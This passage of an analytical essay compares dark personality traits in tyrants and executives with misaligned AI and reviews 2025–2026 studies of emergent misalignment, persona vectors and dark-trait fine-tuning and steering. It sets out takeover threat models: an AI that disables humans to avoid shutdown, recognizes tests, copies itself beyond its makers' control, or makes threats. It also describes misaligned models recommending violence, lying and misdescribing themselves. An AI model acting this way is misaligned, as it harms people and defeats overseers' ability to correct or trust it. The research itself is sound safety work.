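An AI with the alien goals that Yudkowsky and Soares expect would have a *w* of zero toward people, so malice would need a special cause. There are several possible causes.

Human writing contains many examples of malice, so a language model trained on it learns to portray torturers and jilted lovers. A model can portray a motive without having it, but if later training selects among characters, as Marks and colleagues propose, it could select a spiteful one by mistake. The argument that alien goals imply indifference is weakest for models trained on human writing, because it treats suffering as one of countless things a goal might be about. These models already have a detailed concept of suffering, and a goal could attach to it.

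Competitive training could also reward spite. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an AI effectively has a *w* of −1 toward its opponent. This seems more likely to produce ruthless rivalry than cruelty, because the AI learns to reduce the opponent's score, whether or not the opponent feels anything. Developers can weaken the incentive by rewarding joint results.

Even an AI without malice might attack first out of something like fear. If humans could shut it down and it could disable them, both sides would be in the position of Abbink and de Haan's players, who were destructive only when both could strike. The experiment with a defensive option suggests that an AI might have less reason to attack if it could protect itself another way, but that protection would also make the AI harder for people to correct.

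An indifferent AI could cause terrible suffering through threats. It might threaten to torture people because someone it wants to influence cares about them. If that person refuses, the AI gains nothing by carrying out the threat, unless it has committed itself to doing so in advance, perhaps by rewriting its own goals as Bostrom describes. Althaus and Baumann worry that AI systems could inherit from malevolent humans a greater readiness to make and carry out threats, and less willingness to compromise.

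The most direct route to cruelty by an AI is a cruel owner, because it requires no accident in training. An obedient AI with a *w* of zero could still carry out its owner's cruel wishes. Althaus and Baumann cite reports that Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and that Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the slow hanging of men who had plotted to kill him. They acknowledge that historians may look harder for sadistic traits in leaders who did great harm. Still, a few cases are enough to show that sadists can come to rule a country.

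An AI might also copy a cruel person's values imperfectly. Small errors may be less likely to remove cruelty than kindness, since there are many ways to make someone suffer. An error could direct the AI toward something harmless, but we shouldn't assume that an imperfect copy of a sadist's values would be any better than the original.

### Extinction and outcomes worse than death

A sadist has a reason to keep victims alive, because the dead cannot suffer. An indifferent AI could kill everyone as a side effect, but it would have no reason to keep people alive and hurt them, except to make a threat or learn something. Some people would consider a future of endless torture worse than extinction, and Althaus and Baumann warn that advanced technology might let a sadistic ruler create suffering on an unprecedented scale. Human torturers tire and die, and they need helpers who may refuse. An obedient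 AI would remove these limits, and it could keep supplying victims if the ruler's pleasure faded as quickly as participants' pleasure did in Chester's experiments.

Sadism, spite and revenge, which make some human rulers dangerous, are familiar human motives. If developers give an AI more humanlike goals, they may reduce the risk that it kills everyone through indifference, but they also make it more like minds that can hate. People who think nothing could be worse than extinction may readily accept that risk, but those who think torture could be worse have reason to ask which humans the AI would resemble.

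## What has helped and limited dangerous people in power

Hitler, Stalin and Mao did enormous harm without advanced technology, but each needed years to gain power and millions of people to carry out his orders. An AI with the wrong goals might have some of the traits that helped them rise without these limits.

### Dictators who could control themselves

Althaus and Baumann argue that rulers with strong dark traits were behind some of the worst catastrophes in history. Stalin repeatedly turned on former friends and comrades, and he made victims' loved ones watch the torture. Mao's regime tortured and killed millions of people, often on his detailed instructions. Jung Chang and Jon Halliday write that he enjoyed watching torture and imitating the victims, though many specialists consider their biography of him one-sided.

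These men lacked the recklessness that lands many psychopaths in prison. They spent years building a following, and like many dictators they presented themselves as selfless visionaries. They also fooled foreign leaders. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, trusted Hitler for far too long. Winston Churchill saw Chamberlain's mistake but thought his own trust in Stalin was sound. US President Harry Truman also expected Stalin to keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that some of these leaders' statements of trust may have been diplomacy.

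No psychologist assessed these rulers with a checklist, and we read every anecdote knowing what they went on to do. A callous ruler who governed well might never get a reputation for callousness. Power may also have made these men worse, and many dictators purge their colleagues simply to prevent a coup.

Althaus and Baumann accept that fascism, violent communism and religious fundamentalism probably shaped history more than any ruler's personality. They still think personality mattered, because Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did much less harm. But circumstances had also changed, since Khrushchev's colleagues had lived through Stalin's purges and had strong reason to prevent another.

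The sudden deaths of leaders provide a better test. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the country, so a consistent change afterward suggests that the leader made a difference. Economic growth did change, mainly in autocracies. This is good evidence that individual autocrats matter, although the study didn't measure atrocities or personality.

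*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes much of the worst mass violence to ideology. It defines fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means. By its count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of mass killing since 1800, and fanatical groups and governments caused about 69% of all deaths from mass violence in that period. Its writers are not historians, and many of their classifications are debatable. They also believe that the leaders of fanatical movements almost always had strong dark traits, which makes it hard to separate the effects of ideology from those of personality.

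Many fanatics will die for their cause, while a psychopath usually puts himself first. The Psychologist summarizes a similar account by the scholar Waller Newell, in which modern tyrants commit mass murder to create a pure and selfless society. A purely selfish ruler might stop killing once he was rich and safe, but someone who wants to remake the world has no such reason to stop. An AI that maximized paperclips would be like the fanatic in this way, but without his hatred.

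### Dark traits among executives and politicians

If dark traits help people gain power, those traits should be more common among the powerful. Sanz-García and colleagues estimated that 12.9% of people in samples from companies and other organizations were psychopaths, compared with 1.9% in the wider community. The 12.9% estimate is based on three samples totaling 668 people, and the true figure could plausibly be from 3.2% to 24.7%. Not all of these people were managers. One sample was made up of Australian purchasing and supply professionals, and another of staff at an Australian advertising agency, almost half of whom were low-level employees.

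Data from the 261 purchasing professionals apparently also led The Independent to report that around one in five corporate bosses are psychopaths. On a questionnaire, 21% of the group reached a cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations above average, which about 7% of people would reach on a bell curve. The excess is striking, but it does not mean that one in five would count as a psychopath after a clinical interview. A journal later retracted a paper that made the one-in-five claim, though not because of the data. According to Retraction Watch (2018), the senior author had accidentally paraphrased a dissertation by a student at another university.

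Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), in *Corporate Psychopathy*, used the PCL-R to assess the third sample, 203 American managers and professionals. Most of the group had few or no psychopathic traits. The average score was 3.6 out of 40, and four fifths scored 3 or less, but eight people (3.9%) reached the cut-off of 30. When the researchers converted the scores to a shorter version of the test, the group's average was slightly lower than that of a community sample, but far more of the group were above the cut-off (3% compared with 0.2%).

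Eight people are too few for a precise estimate, and the result is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 8%. Babiak made all the ratings while working as a consultant to the companies, and nobody else scored the same people independently. The companies had picked the participants for management training. Truthdig's *1 in 10 Wall Streeters Is a Psychopath* includes a statement from one of the researchers that the 4% figure does not apply to managers in general or to chief executives.

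Psychopathy was unrelated to rank in this sample. More psychopathic managers got better ratings for communication (a correlation of 0.33) and strategic thinking (0.30), but worse ones for teamwork (−0.71) and overall performance (−0.41). Even so, two of the nine people who scored 25 or higher for psychopathy were vice-presidents.

Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined 92 studies and concluded that people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, according to Iowa State University (2018). Other people rated women with these tendencies as worse leaders, but did not rate men with them as worse. Landay and Harms think that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath, but that companies are failing to screen out dangerous men. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists are more likely to become leaders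 because they are extraverted, but are no more effective than other leaders.

WU Vienna (2022) describes a study of six chief executives involved in enormous frauds, including those at Enron and Lehman Brothers. Their PCL-R scores were above the population average but below the threshold for psychopathy. Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a person can help ruin a large company without being a psychopath by this test.

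The evidence on politicians is weaker. Althaus and Baumann cite a study by Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros in which experts rated politicians with autocratic tendencies higher on the dark triad than the average politician, but warn that the experts may have been biased. The ratings are also somewhat circular, because autocratic acts, such as jailing critics, also look callous. In a 2022 survey by Jürgen Maier and colleagues, candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on D, on a five-point scale, than German students had in other research. But the candidates answered only six questions, and they differed from the students in many ways besides their interest in power.

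Most of these people worked in companies or democracies, where laws and colleagues limit what a ruthless person can gain. Dark traits may be a much greater advantage in a revolution or a collapsing state, where anyone reluctant to betray or murder a rival is at risk.

### Why callousness without impulsiveness is dangerous

A callous person who acts on impulse will often get into trouble before gaining much power. An invented example shows how strong this filter could be. Suppose that impulsive callous people have a 10% chance each year of committing a crime that sends them to prison, and that self-controlled callous people have a 0.5% chance. The shares who will have gone to prison within 20 years are:

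- Impulsive: 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> = 88%
- Self-controlled: 1 − 0.995<sup>20</sup> = 10%

If half of all callous people were impulsive and half were self-controlled, about 90% of those who had been to prison would be impulsive. About 88% of those who had not been to prison, and who could still become ministers or chief executives, would be self-controlled. A researcher who studied only prisoners would conclude that callous people are nearly always impulsive.

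*Reimagining malevolence* makes the related point that violent people may matter less in the long run because they tend to end up in prison or dead. Current tests pick out the people whose harm is most obvious, who are not necessarily those who do the most harm.

Research on ordinary workplaces partly supports this view. In a meta-analysis described in PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, psychopathy worsened people's conduct at work, mostly because of "secondary" traits, which are roughly the impulsive and antisocial ones. The callous and manipulative traits did less damage.

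Babiak and colleagues found a different pattern. When they adjusted for the overlap between the four facets, only the interpersonal one, which covers charm and manipulation, predicted poor teamwork and performance. Coworkers may resent a manipulator even if he is patient. Few managers in the sample had high scores, so the meta-analysis probably deserves more weight, but we should not assume that self-control hides callousness.

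Developers filter AI models in a similar way, by retraining or discarding those that misbehave openly. The models that remain either have acceptable goals or have enough restraint to look as if they do.

### Most perpetrators were ordinary people

A dictator who orders a massacre needs other people to carry it out. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning used postwar testimony from members of Reserve Police Battalion 101 to study one such group. The battalion was a German unit of about 500 men, mostly middle-aged and from the Hamburg area, who had held ordinary jobs. In July 1942 their commander, Wilhelm Trapp, told them to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish village. Trapp was in tears, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen men accepted. The battalion killed roughly 1,500 people that day,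 although Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to the shooting avoided it or stopped partway through.

The battalion went on to shoot tens of thousands more people. If between 1% and 8% of its members were psychopaths, as studies of the general population might suggest, it had between 5 and 40 of them, too few to explain why most of the men took part. Two historians have proposed explanations that don't require abnormal personalities. Browning emphasizes conformity, since a man who refused was leaving an awful job to his comrades. Daniel Goldhagen used much of the same testimony to argue that the men killed because they hated Jews.

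Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s seemed to show how far ordinary people will obey. A researcher told each participant to give a man in another room a stronger electric shock each time the man answered a question wrongly. The man was an accomplice, and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

Later research has complicated Milgram's result. The psychologist Gina Perry found in his archive that the experimenter had often gone beyond the script to press people to continue. Many participants had suspected that the shocks were fake, and those who believed they were real were more likely to stop. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants were cooperating with a scientific project they thought worthwhile. In a partial replication published in 2009, Jerry Burger stopped the experiment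 at 150 volts for ethical reasons, when 70% of participants were ready to continue. Many people will apparently help to hurt a stranger when ordered to, but they also seem to need a reason to do it.

Alan Fiske and Tage Rai go further in *Virtuous Violence* (2014), arguing that most violence is morally motivated. People who kill for honor, revenge or their country usually feel that they are doing the right thing. This fits the fanatics well, Trapp's tears less well, and robbers hardly at all. It is also hard to tell a motive from an excuse that someone thought of later, and D, the common core of the dark traits, includes beliefs that serve as such excuses. The claim about "most" violence is difficult to test because nobody has a representative list of violent acts, but Fiske and Rai's many examples show that people can do terrible things without lacking moral feeling.

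An AI seeking human help could therefore get it from decent people, by persuading them that its cause was just or by giving each of them a small task that looked harmless. In one of Milgram's variations, participants did another part of the procedure while someone else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 continued to the end.

### Would the limits on tyrants restrain an AI?

Even the most powerful dictators had weaknesses that an AI might not share. The table assumes an AI capable enough to run on its own and make copies of itself.

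| Limit | Effect on tyrants | Effect on such an AI |
|---|---|---|
| One body | A bomb nearly killed Hitler in 1944, and a stroke ended Stalin's rule | Very little once copies run in several places |
| Fatigue | A ruler must sleep, and can attend to only a few matters each day | Very little, though more work requires more chips |
| Ageing | Stalin and Mao died in office, and their successors reversed some of their policies | None from age itself, but developers can replace it with a newer model |
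| Need for followers | Soldiers, police and officials can refuse, desert or plot | Strong while it depends on human labor, weak if machines can do the work |
| Rivals | Foreign armies defeated Hitler | Strong if humans or other AIs of similar ability oppose it |

The need for followers is probably the most important of these limits, especially early on. Suppose that a secret plot needs *n* people, and that each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is:

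P(secret) = 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

If each conspirator independently has a 99% chance of cooperating, the chance that all of them cooperate is about 37% for 100 people and 5% for 300. An AI could replace the 300 people with copies of itself. If all the copies always made the same choice, the chance would be 99% however many there were. Real copies of a language model can behave differently when they receive different instructions, so the figure would be lower, but the copies would still have much more in common than 300 human conspirators.

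Secrecy matters less to a tyrant who already controls the state. He can punish people who refuse, and many of his followers may agree with him. But even willing killers can break down. Shooting people at close range distressed many German perpetrators of the Holocaust, which was one reason the Nazi leadership turned to gas. Machines would not feel this distress, but an AI might still have trouble using other AI systems if their developers had trained them to refuse.

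Tyrants' mistakes have often helped their rivals. The Nazis' rejection of "Jewish physics" hampered their nuclear program, and Hitler broke a useful pact with Stalin after less than two years. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes such errors as an inherent weakness of fanaticism, because fanatics reject inconvenient facts and struggle to keep allies. An indifferent AI would have no dogma about physics and no hatred to spoil an alliance. It might be a more reliable partner than Hitler for as long as it needed people.

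### Limits that apply only to AI

AI also has weaknesses that no tyrant had. A dictator on the run can survive with little more than food and a hiding place, while a large AI model needs specialized chips, cooling and a constant supply of electricity. People make those chips in a small number of complex factories. An AI that killed or alienated the workers too early would destroy its own means of survival.

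An AI's makers have powers over it that Stalin's colleagues never had over him. They can save a copy of the model, put it in the same situation a thousand times and see how often it betrays them. They can also examine its internal activity, retrain it or switch it off. Copying helps the makers as well as the AI, because a flaw they find in one copy will probably be in all of them. These powers are less useful if the model can recognize a test, and the makers may lose them altogether if someone steals the model or it copies itself to computers outside their control.

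An AI also has no official position that gives it a claim on people's obedience. Stalin rose through a party whose members were used to following instructions, and Hitler became chancellor of a state that already had an army, courts and police. Officials obeyed these men partly because of their positions. Without such a position, an AI would at first have to work through people who hold one.

An AI could lose these weaknesses without attacking anyone. If companies and governments let AI run more of the power grid, chip production and the armed forces, switching it off would do more damage and it would need fewer human workers. People might give an AI this control because it runs these systems well, whereas a tyrant has to seize it.

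### Judging an indifferent AI by the record of tyrants

While AI still depends on people, it could probably do less than tyrants have done. Hitler and Stalin had armies, secret police and millions of supporters. A hostile AI in a data center would have none of these, and its makers could switch it off.

The historical record of atrocities would be far too reassuring a guide to an AI that no longer needed human labor and that its makers could not stop. The ten deadliest atrocities since 1800 killed about 181 million people, roughly 2% of the number alive today. Even the worst rulers had reason to leave most people alive, because they needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers. Fanaticism was the main cause of all but two of these atrocities, and one of the exceptions was the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, who was driven by greed. He is perhaps the closest match to an indifferent AI, but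 he needed Congolese workers to collect rubber. An AI with machines to do the work would have no such reason to spare anyone.

Lists of atrocities also tend to leave out much of the harm caused by indifference. This one counts only intentional mass killing, so it excludes accidental famines. Yet the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, an attempt to industrialize China quickly, was one of the deadliest in history. An AI that took over farmland, water or energy for its own projects could similarly kill people without intending to.

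The human record would lead us to expect too much deliberate cruelty from an indifferent AI. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* asks why "pure conquerors", unlike fanatics, would want to inflict extreme and eternal suffering on anyone. An indifferent AI would be a pure conqueror in this sense.

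## Dark traits in language models: the experiments

Researchers can deliberately make a language model misbehave and then question it thousands of times, whereas historians can study tyrants only after the fact. Since 2025, researchers have done this in several ways, and some of the resulting models look a good deal like antisocial people. How much the likeness means depends on how the researchers trained the models and what they asked them.

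### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. (Fine-tuning is further training on a relatively small set of examples.) The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples is called emergent misalignment.

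Bad advice has an even stronger effect than bad code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each subject. When they asked the copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, such as advice never to see a doctor.

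These models display malice to strangers and gain nothing by it, so they are closer to cruelty, or perhaps a parody of it, than to indifference. The careful, strategic psychopath in Nerantzi's analogy would instead hide bad intentions and give sound advice to anyone who might be useful later.

### The characters behind the misbehavior

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into components called features, many of which respond to a recognizable theme. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had increased and tested each by steering, which means adding to a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it:

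new activity = old activity + α × *v*

Here *v* is the feature's direction, and α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it.

The most influential feature responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing it made the misaligned copies behave better. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice, so some of the misaligned answers may be closer to bad jokes than to threats.

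Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar directions by a simpler method, described in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). They took a model's activity under instructions to be evil and subtracted its activity under instructions to be kind. The difference is a "persona vector", which can serve as *v* in the formula above. Narrow fine-tuning moved models along such vectors, and Chen and colleagues proposed that this shift explains emergent misalignment.

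These findings fit the proposal by Marks and colleagues that later training selects among characters a model learned in pretraining. Suppose, as an invented example, that a malicious character would write insecure code half the time and a well-meaning one only 5% of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious by 10, so three examples raise the odds from 1 to 1,000 to even. Real training works through many small adjustments and needs far more examples, but strengthening a character who would write insecure code may still be the easiest way to make such code more likely. The model could then also express that character's views on other subjects, such as money and the human race, which might explain why a few bad answers have such a broad effect.

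Wang and colleagues found some direct signs of a villainous persona in o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. After they rewarded a version of it for insecure code, its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". Training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code removed almost all of GPT-4o's misalignment, and training on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

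### One villain or several?

Follow-up studies in 2026 found that the fine-tuned models act like villains on some questions but not others, which suggests that fine-tuning does not simply replace the Assistant with a villain.

Li and colleagues measured how far each test question was from the training examples in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The farther a question was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and used the layer that gave the best result, so the relationship is probably weaker for single questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions will bring out bad answers.

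The format of the examples matters as well as their content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as program code, the same errors produced much less misalignment. Such format changes roughly halved the effect on average. They also found that training on medical advice and training on financial advice changed models' internals in similar ways (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction), while the changes from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04).

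Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. They note that a model they merely told to be evil gave bad answers however far the question was from any training set. But that instruction accompanies every question, whereas fine-tuning provides no such reminder. People also show their character more in some situations than in others. The results are strong evidence against a single evil persona that appears on every topic, but weaker evidence against a set of personas that different topics bring out.

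Domingues and colleagues found similar variety when they trained eight models on each of 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior, from deception to hatred of humans. Many pairs of the resulting models gave the same share of misaligned answers to eight standard questions. In 68% of those pairs, the two models still differed substantially on at least one kind of misbehavior. The training also affected some models more than others. One of the newest, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, though this may be because the training method altered only part of the model, which has an unusual design.

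Some misaligned models describe themselves as good. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of one model on six kinds of bad examples, then showed each copy descriptions of a well-behaved AI and a misaligned one and asked which it resembled. The copies trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice almost always picked the misaligned AI. The copies trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice picked the well-behaved one every time. But when the researchers sampled ten answers to each of 350 sensitive questions, each of these last three copies gave at least one harmful answer to most of the questions, and the copy trained on bad security advice did so for 97% of them. The insecure-code copy also recognized its harmful answers as its own only 14% of the time.

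The model's behavior may have a more mundane explanation than the dishonesty or self-deception we would suspect in a person. A preliminary look at its internal activity suggested that it represents harmful behavior and self-description separately, so training can change one and leave the other mostly unchanged, even though the two go together in people.

We do not know exactly where the villains come from. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether they come from stories about dangerous AI by comparing models whose pretraining text portrayed AI differently. It reports that all of the models became misaligned after bad fine-tuning, even those that had behaved best beforehand. Human villains in the pretraining text may be a sufficient source. But Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found persona features in four more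 models and concluded that text on the relevant themes is not enough to cause the effect. The structure of the answers, or phrasing typical of model-written text, also plays an important part. Wang and colleagues likewise found that flawed answers written by people barely activated the toxic persona.

### Training models on dark questionnaire answers

Emergent misalignment produces villainous models by accident. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) set out to produce models with particular dark traits and compare them with people.

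First, 318 adults completed the Short Dark Triad, an empathy questionnaire and several behavioral tests. In one test, a participant could earn more by misleading another player. Another test used ten moral dilemmas, each with a hard version and a clear-cut one. In the hard version of one dilemma, a drug with lethal side effects might cure a lethal disease, so rules and consequences favor different choices. In the clear-cut version, the disease is only flu, and both count against using the drug.

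The researchers then fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on older questionnaires for the three traits. Each example paired a statement, such as "It is wise to flatter important people", with the answer a person with the trait would give. The Machiavellian set had only 36 examples. Half the correct answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so a model could not succeed by agreeing with everything.

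Training on all three sets together raised the share of clear-cut dilemmas in which models endorsed harm from 22.3% to 44.3%. In hard dilemmas, the share rose from 49.6% to 71.9%. Training on the Machiavellian set alone raised the share in clear-cut dilemmas even more, to 54%. The models also told selfish lies in 48% of the available opportunities, up from 34%.

Their scores on the Short Dark Triad, which shares no statements with the training sets, show how imprecise the training was:

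| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian answers | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissistic answers | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathic answers | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three sets | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

Every dark variant scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait it was trained on. The models trained on Machiavellianism even scored higher on psychopathy than the models trained on psychopathy. One reason is that the untrained models already scored highest on Machiavellianism. Another is that the researchers had to drop 20 of the 64 psychopathy statements for OpenAI's models to comply with the company's rules. But psychopathy scores also rose the most in every row, so all the training sets seem to have pushed the models in much the same direction. This looks more like a general shift toward bad answers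 than like three distinct personalities. It might be a counterpart of the Dark Factor, the common core of the dark traits in people, or just a tendency to choose whichever answer sounds worse.

Lulla and colleagues say that the models' profiles closely mirror the human ones, but the human results are a weaker standard than this suggests. In the abstract, they describe affective dissonance (pleasure at other people's suffering) as a central deficit connecting the dark traits. In their network analysis, however, affective resonance (concern for people in distress) was the most central measure, with a centrality score of 1.21, compared with 1.07 for psychopathy and 1.00 for dissonance.

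The difference matters because a lack of resonance is indifference, while dissonance is close to sadism. Dissonance did predict psychopathy better than resonance in a separate analysis, so it is unclear which matters more. The comparison is weakest for narcissism. Lulla and colleagues report that narcissistic models lied more and claimed more cognitive empathy, as narcissistic people did. But all their measures together predicted a person's narcissism slightly worse than guessing the average for everyone.

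The researchers argue that the models generalized to behavior that the training never mentioned. This is doubtful for lying, because the Machiavellian set taught models to agree that they would cheat if they were unlikely to get caught, and to disagree that there is no excuse for lying. The researchers also included a standing instruction that told the models to "emulate behavioral patterns associated with specific traits". That instruction cannot explain the whole result, because models trained on the opposite answers became less dark, but it does mean that the models were to some extent doing what they were asked.

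### Steering a model toward dark traits

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Meta's Llama 3.3 70B without changing its weights. They had the model respond to 140 questionnaire statements, first as a ruthless manipulator and then as a kind and honest person, and looked for the features that differed most between the two roles. They chose three, labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences", and strengthened them all at once.

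On a five-point scale, the model's callousness score rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while its cognitive empathy score fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. Berg and Lulla compare this with people who have dark traits, who can usually tell what others feel but share those feelings less. However, the empathy questionnaire relies on self-reports of how well respondents read emotions, and nobody tested whether the steered model could do this.

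The two papers score affective dissonance in opposite directions. In Lulla and colleagues' paper, a high score means little pleasure in suffering, and Machiavellian fine-tuning lowered the score from 4.64 to 2.39. In Berg and Lulla's, a high score means a lot of pleasure, and steering raised it from 1.25 to 2.33. Subtracting Berg and Lulla's scores from 6 converts them to the first paper's scale, where steering lowered the score from 4.75 to 3.67. Both methods made models give more sadistic answers, and fine-tuning had about twice the effect.

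Berg and Lulla also wrote 12 short scenarios about everyday conduct, such as whether to report a colleague's mistake for personal advantage. They compared the results with those from several other conditions, including steering with features they had found by searching for labels such as "narcissistic":

| Condition | Dark conduct in scenarios (1–5) | Harm endorsed, clear-cut dilemmas | Harm endorsed, hard dilemmas |
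|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Three dark features strengthened | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
| Same features suppressed | 1.33 | 40% | 36% |
| Features found by label | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| Instruction to be Machiavellian | 4.83 | 40% | 50% |

The scenario results support the researchers' account, since only the three chosen features and the outright instruction made the answers darker. The dilemma results do not support it, because endorsement of harm rose both when the researchers strengthened the dark features and when they suppressed them. Perhaps any strong interference with the model's activity disrupts its moral judgments. Berg and Lulla could have tested this by steering with randomly chosen features, but they did not.

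The average in the scenarios changed by 0.77 points. The paper describes this as an effect of 10.62 standard deviations, far above the 0.8 that counts as large in psychology. The figure is so high because the standard deviation was only about 0.07. It came from five repetitions with the same model, which gave nearly the same answers each time, whereas in a human study it would reflect how much people differ from one another. An average of 2.15 is still on the considerate side of the scale.

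### Did the models become more deceptive?

In Berg and Lulla's most surprising result, steering made the model more exploitative but no more deceptive. They suggest that safety training may have protected honesty especially well. If so, a misaligned model might be callous but fairly truthful, which would be unusual in a psychopath.

Their main test of deception was a game like the one in the earlier study, in which the model can mislead another player for gain. The model gave the same answers under every condition, even when its instructions said that it manipulated others for personal gain. It also recommended the same option after the researchers swapped the payoffs of the two options. It seems to have recommended option B by default, whatever the reward, so the test could hardly have shown a difference between conditions.

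Two of the 12 scenarios provide better evidence. In one, the model could let a colleague take the blame for something, and in the other it could hide a defect from someone buying a car. Steering left both answers at the most honest end of the scale. These scenarios could detect a change, because neither answer can have been below 3 under the Machiavellian instruction, which produced an average of 4.83 over all 12 scenarios, or 58 points out of 60.

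But two questions is a small sample, and other results look like deception even though they weren't labeled that way. The steered model became more willing to let a useful misunderstanding continue and to claim credit for a team's work. In one dilemma, it switched to endorsing a choice to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. "Exploitation without deception" is therefore too strong a description, although the model may have been more willing to mislead by silence than to cheat a buyer.

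Fine-tuning, by contrast, did increase lying in Lulla and colleagues' models. It can do so in Llama 3.3 70B too. Domingues and colleagues measured each change as a share of the room left for it:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Deception in this model rose by an average of 0.446 across their training sets, more than any other kind of misbehavior. A rise of that size would take a model from deceiving in 50% of cases to about 72%. Deception also rose in the other seven models, though only trivially in Qwen3.8-27B. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. So if safety training protects this model's honesty, a modest amount of bad fine-tuning undoes that protection. Berg and Lulla's three features probably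 did not include whatever controls lying.

### Can a language model take a personality test?

Personality questionnaires rely on respondents having fairly stable traits and some ability to observe them. It is uncertain whether language models have either. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which models agreed that they were extroverted and also that they were introverted, or got quite different scores when researchers changed the order of the answer options.

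Popa and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using about 1,000 everyday situations for each dark trait and asking seven models to choose what to do. The scores still depended on the setting. Compared with neutral instructions, most models chose fewer Machiavellian and narcissistic options when they were supposedly applying for a job at a psychological treatment center, and most chose more when the job was to lead a painful reorganization. An explicit request to appear ruthless raised most models' scores on these two traits by more than 70 percentage points.

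People also fake such tests, for similar reasons. A psychologist who catches a job applicant faking assumes the applicant has a true personality that the answers hide. But it is unclear whether a model's answers under neutral instructions are any truer than its other answers. They may just be what the model produces when it has no hint about which character to play.

The same dilemmas can give different results in different studies. In Lulla and colleagues' study, models without dark training had to answer yes or no, and they endorsed harm in 49.6% of the hard dilemmas. In Berg and Lulla's study, which used a five-point scale, the figure was 20%. The answer format may not fully explain the gap, because the second study tested only one of the seven models, but the gap is about as large as the effects the researchers were looking for.

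The samples are also smaller than they look. Lulla and colleagues ran each version of each model five times and analyzed the runs as if they were separate individuals. Running one model more times gives a more precise estimate of how it answers, but no information about how other models answer. As evidence about language models in general, the first study has seven cases and the second has one.

All of these tests consist of single questions, and one answer cannot show the long-term scheming typical of Machiavellians. Lulla and colleagues left out the games that depend on feedback from round to round because those games did not suit the method. Their fine-tuned models also became poor at following ordinary instructions because they had learned to give very short answers, and an AI with that handicap would be bad at conspiring.

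### A character, a questionnaire style or a disposition

The dark answers could have three sources. The models might be playing a human character they learned from text. They might have learned a style of answering that favors whichever response sounds worst. Or training might have changed their dispositions, and the change would persist when nobody was asking about personality or morals.

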